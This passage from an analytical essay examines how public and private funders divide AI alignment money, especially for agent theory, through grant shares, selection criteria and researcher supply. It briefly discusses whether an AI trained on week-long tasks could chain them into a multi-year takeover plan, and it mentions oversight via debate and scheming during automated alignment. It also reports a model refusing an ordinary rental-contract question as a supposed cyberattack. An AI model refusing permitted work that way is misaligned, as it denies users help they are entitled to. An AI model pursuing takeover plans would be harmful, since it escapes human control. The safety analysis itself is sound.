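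The strict column adds up to £609,000. The three funders' totals come to about £98 million, counting Schmidt Sciences' first two rounds as $16 million and ignoring the overlap from ARIA's and Schmidt Sciences' contributions to the Alignment Project. The strict share is therefore 0.6 per cent and the wide share 2.5 per cent. These figures count none of the 50 unsorted grants as agent-theoretic, so the wide share is surely too low and the strict share may be too. If one in ten of the Alignment Project's grants met the strict definition, the strict share would rise to 2.9 per cent.

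### What private funders give

One private grant in 2026 was larger than ARIA's and UK AISI's programmes combined. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $160 million (about £120 million) to Resolution, a non-profit that Irving and others founded that June. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Transformer estimates that the same funder gave about $12 million in total to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

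Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is for alignment theory together with experiments. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution lists five research areas that excite it. One is game theory, which includes agent foundations as one of three topics. If the base were split equally among the areas and then among those topics, agent foundations would get $7.2 million (£5.4 million), about 34 times the estimate for Kosoy's ARIA grant. It could also get nothing, because Resolution plans to start with only some of the areas, depending on which research directors it hires.

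A total for private grants to agent theory alone is hard to find, so these figures do not show whether public funders have overtaken private ones. CORAL offers one small direct comparison. An average first-year ARIA grant would have covered about half of its spending for a year, so public money mattered a good deal to that group while it lasted.

Private funders can also move faster. Resolution went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks, the same amount of time the Alignment Project gave applicants just to submit a 500-word description and a budget.

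### Do funders doubt that the theory applies?

Among funders, Schmidt Sciences comes nearest to the view that theorems about idealised agents reveal little about trained neural networks. It has asked researchers to find out when the word "goal" stops being useful for predicting a model's behaviour, and which theoretical predictions hold up in practice. But both sceptics of the theory and people who hope it is right would ask these questions.

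UK AISI seems more convinced of the value of agent-theoretic work. It gave agent foundations its own part of the learning-theory agenda, and Irving, its chief scientist when the grants were awarded, thinks idealisation is often the purpose of theory. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving argued that data from today's models can't establish how a superintelligent one will behave, because today's models are all below or near human level. One remedy is to model the stronger system mathematically and work out what would happen.

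However, enthusiasm for theory may not extend to agent theory. The provable guarantees that Lincoln and Goldwasser praised could be about a debate protocol or a defence against backdoors. UK AISI published statements from seven advisers, and none of them mentions a theory of agents.

ARIA's position is different again, because it could leave out agent theory without doubting it. A gatekeeper works the same way whatever the AI's goals are. Kosoy's grant is the exception, and the most likely reason ARIA made it is that the research shares mathematics with the world models.

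Reviewers' comments would show how much reviewers doubted agent-theoretic work. Without those comments, outsiders can't tell whether a theorist's proposal failed because "real networks don't have utility functions" or because its budget was vague.

### Do the criteria favour near-term use?

On paper, funders' selection criteria work against agent theory. The Alignment Project required every proposal to show a route to use. In its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences asked for a plausible argument that the work would "meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI systems", and it assessed whether the scope suited the budget and duration. It also gave "we will explore…" as an example of the vague methods that make a proposal uncompetitive, and a good deal of agent theory begins with that kind of open-ended exploration.

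The actionability test may well have kept some agent theory from being funded, but it was not a general bar to theory. Criteria like these should hurt all abstract work, yet five of the ten described Alignment Project grants are mainly theoretical. Bergemann and Morris will produce only principles, but they can say that people who govern AI systems would use them, while a theorist studying what makes something an agent often can't name a user.

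ARIA's theory call makes this explanation less convincing. The call was open to unusual mathematics and to problems that no company had yet faced, but the strict count was still one in 22. ARIA did reward usefulness, but it meant usefulness to its other teams, which has little to do with how soon the work can be used.

A call's subject probably affects the agent-theoretic share more than its scoring criteria do. Schmidt Sciences' first two rounds were about testing language models and about inference-time compute, which left very little room for a general theory of agents, however generous the reviewers were. Scores broken down by criterion would show whether the Alignment Project's agent theorists did worse on actionability than on the other four criteria. Of the three funders, only UK AISI could provide such scores for a call where agent theory was plainly in scope.

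### Do the terms shut out people without an employer?

The Alignment Project's rule about employers could plausibly affect agent theory more than economics or statistics, because agent theory developed largely on private funding, some of it in very small organisations. UK AISI's offer to find hosts for independent researchers makes the rule less restrictive, but a researcher without a contract still has one more thing to arrange in a six-week window.

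ARIA can pay individuals directly, so if employment rules were keeping agent theory from being funded, one would expect ARIA to fund more of it. Six of its 22 theory projects are outside universities: two with independent researchers, one with a company and three with small institutes or charities. But the two independent researchers, Corfield and Capucci, both work on category theory, and the only strictly agent-theoretic project had an institutional host, the charity ALTER.

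The comparison is imperfect because ARIA's call differed from UK AISI's in subject as well as terms, but it suggests that relaxing the rule wouldn't be enough by itself. The missing figures are how many people UK AISI turned away at the eligibility check, how many asked it to find them a host, and how many never applied because they assumed they were ineligible.

### Did few agent theorists apply?

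Shallow Review counts only 65 papers across its nine lines of theoretical safety research, and 39 of those are in five lines that concern agents in general. Agent foundations and formal predictions of how powerful systems will behave have ten each, corrigibility has nine, the learning-theoretic agenda has six, and tiling agents (the study of agents that modify themselves) has four.

Suppose each of the 39 papers came from a separate team, every team applied to the Alignment Project, and UK AISI treated them like everyone else. At the overall success rate of 7.5 per cent, they would have won

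39 × 0.075 = 2.9

grants, or about three of the 60. The real number of applicants was probably lower, since some researchers wrote several of the papers. It could also be higher, because Arb Research, which produced the review, concedes that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", and early work on agents is often neither. Doubling the number of teams would still give only about six grants.

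Agent theory's small share of the Alignment Project can be explained without bias. UK AISI also sought applicants from areas it thought the field underrated, and it received applications from 466 institutions, many of which must have been new to the subject. Each economist or statistician who applied reduced agent theorists' share of the pool.

This explanation is easy to check, if UK AISI chose to. Suppose 40 of the applications were agent-theoretic. With 101 of about 800 making the shortlist, the chance that none of the 40 did so by luck alone is

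(1 − 0.126)^40 = 0.5 per cent

so a zero would be strong evidence that reviewers marked the subject down. A shortlist with five of them would suggest that they hadn't. Counts by research area at each stage would be enough, with no need to identify anyone.

The size of the pool of researchers depends partly on funding, because people train for subjects that pay. CORAL's failed appeal for a third researcher's salary suggests that at least one group was short of money, not people.

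### The case for a larger share

Some of the disputes that matter most to safety are about agents in general. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Tom Reed asked Irving about one of them. Rohin Shah, a former DeepMind colleague of Irving's, had argued that developers will mostly train AIs on tasks lasting a week, or at most a month, and that the AIs won't learn to take over the world because that strategy can't work on such a short timescale. Irving called this "a completely wrong argument" because the length of a plan is different from the length of its steps. An AI that has learned to finish week-long tasks and correct its own errors might chain those tasks into a plan that lasts years.

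Whether a long plan succeeds can depend heavily on error correction. Suppose a three-year plan has 156 week-long steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of success. If a single failure ruins the plan, it succeeds 0.03 per cent of the time. If the AI can notice a failed step and retry it once, each step succeeds 99.75 per cent of the time, and the whole plan 68 per cent. This doesn't show that an AI trained on short tasks would *want* to carry out a long plan, which is the other half of Shah's point. Strict agent theory is meant to answer questions like what goals an agent forms from a given kind of training. Experiments on current models can't fully answer that question because those models can't yet carry out plans that long.

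Irving has a similar worry about oversight experiments. Present models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can debate for hours over dozens of points. Experiments therefore can't yet show how a long debate between much stronger systems would go, though theorists can already describe one on paper.

Diversification is another reason. According to Reed's summary, Irving thinks theory is "dramatically underexplored" because AI companies have repeatedly succeeded by tinkering. Resolution adds that safety research at the companies has collapsed into too few bets, most purely empirical. It also expects some ideas from agent foundations to be useful sooner than intended, as additions to the methods developers already use on language models. That would weaken the usual objection that agent theory is about a distant ideal. Resolution doesn't give an example,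 though, so this expectation is speculative.

### The case against

Irving remembers Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, taking a different view at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that if a model was trained on plenty of good behaviour and scaled up, the good behaviour would generalise. If that is right, a theory of agents is interesting but not urgent. Reed made a similar argument about current systems, saying that more capable models generalise better. Irving replied that Anthropic's Claude Fable had recently refused to help with a question about a rental contract, apparently because it mistook the request for a cyberattack. One mistaken refusal doesn't prove much, but models that behave well below human level may still not behave well above it. The two sides disagree about whether behaviour will change sharply as models pass human level, and neither has data from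 that stage.

The more practical objection is that theory is too slow. Resolution, which wants more theory, says that none of the existing theory non-profits has yet changed how developers build the largest models, and that doing so in the next two or three years would be immensely difficult. A two-year grant that began in early 2026 will end in early 2028, leaving between a few months and a little over a year to use the result if those two to three years are counted from Resolution's launch. Agent theory faces a greater delay than most theory because its results usually need a further step to connect them to a trained network. ARIA had already redirected £18 million, partly because AI was advancing faster than its plan assumed.

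This objection assumes that superintelligence arrives on roughly that schedule. If it takes fifteen years, agent theory has time to mature, and the money looks well spent. A funder who is unsure of the date has a reason to pay for some slow work, but not necessarily for more than it pays for now.

### Cheaper proofs

AI may also shorten the work itself. Resolution cites coding agents, which have been good enough to run experiments since late 2025, and frontier models that can do research mathematics. As an example, it notes that AI disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Models can also propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs. Resolution argues for automating theory because theory offers more ways to check whether a result is right than experiments aimed at raising a score. Agent theory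 has already benefited slightly from AI, as GPT-6 Astra improved a regret bound for Kosoy and Pathak.

Resolution's founders doubt that proving things is the bottleneck, though. The hardest part of mathematics, they suggest, "may be choosing good definitions", and they say the models don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. Suppose a theorist spends 60 per cent of a project on proofs and 40 per cent on finding the right definitions, and AI makes the proofs ten times faster. The project then takes

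0.40 + 0.60 / 10 = 0.46

of the original time. It is a little over twice as fast, and 87 per cent of what remains is work on definitions.

Agent theory depends on definitions more than most subjects do, so on this reckoning it gains less than the complexity theory of debate, where researchers already have precise problems. But finding a definition also involves rejecting bad ones, and a model that is good at counterexamples can help with that even if it can't propose a good definition. The theorist who took four months to see that a definition of non-interference ruled out bringing coffee could have asked a model to test it on a hundred everyday actions, and might have found the problem the same day.

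Mistakes in such work are hard to catch. A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions, but it can't detect that "accepts correction" has been defined in a way no overseer would recognise. Resolution points to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, and accepts that automation might not work in time even if the AIs involved aren't scheming.

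Cheaper proofs don't necessarily make research programmes cheaper. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from heavy use of AI, which requires a lot of computing and good security, since developers may not share their best models with groups that lack it. An average ARIA theory grant would pay for a researcher or two but not for much of the computing and security. Small groups may therefore need larger grants, or access to models through someone else, to benefit from the same advances.

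A shortage of researchers may also limit how much money the field could absorb. Raising the strict share to 5 per cent of the three funders' £98 million would bring it to £4.9 million, or about 31 grants of ARIA's average first-year size. That is almost one grant for every agent-theory paper in Shallow Review's list. Resolution says that a lack of experienced researchers who could found teams is one of the limits on spending in alignment, and admits that its own hiring may make the shortage worse. It doesn't plan to take on people who still need much mentoring. A funder that wanted many more agent theorists would have to pay for some of them to learn the subject first, and six-month grants are too short for that.
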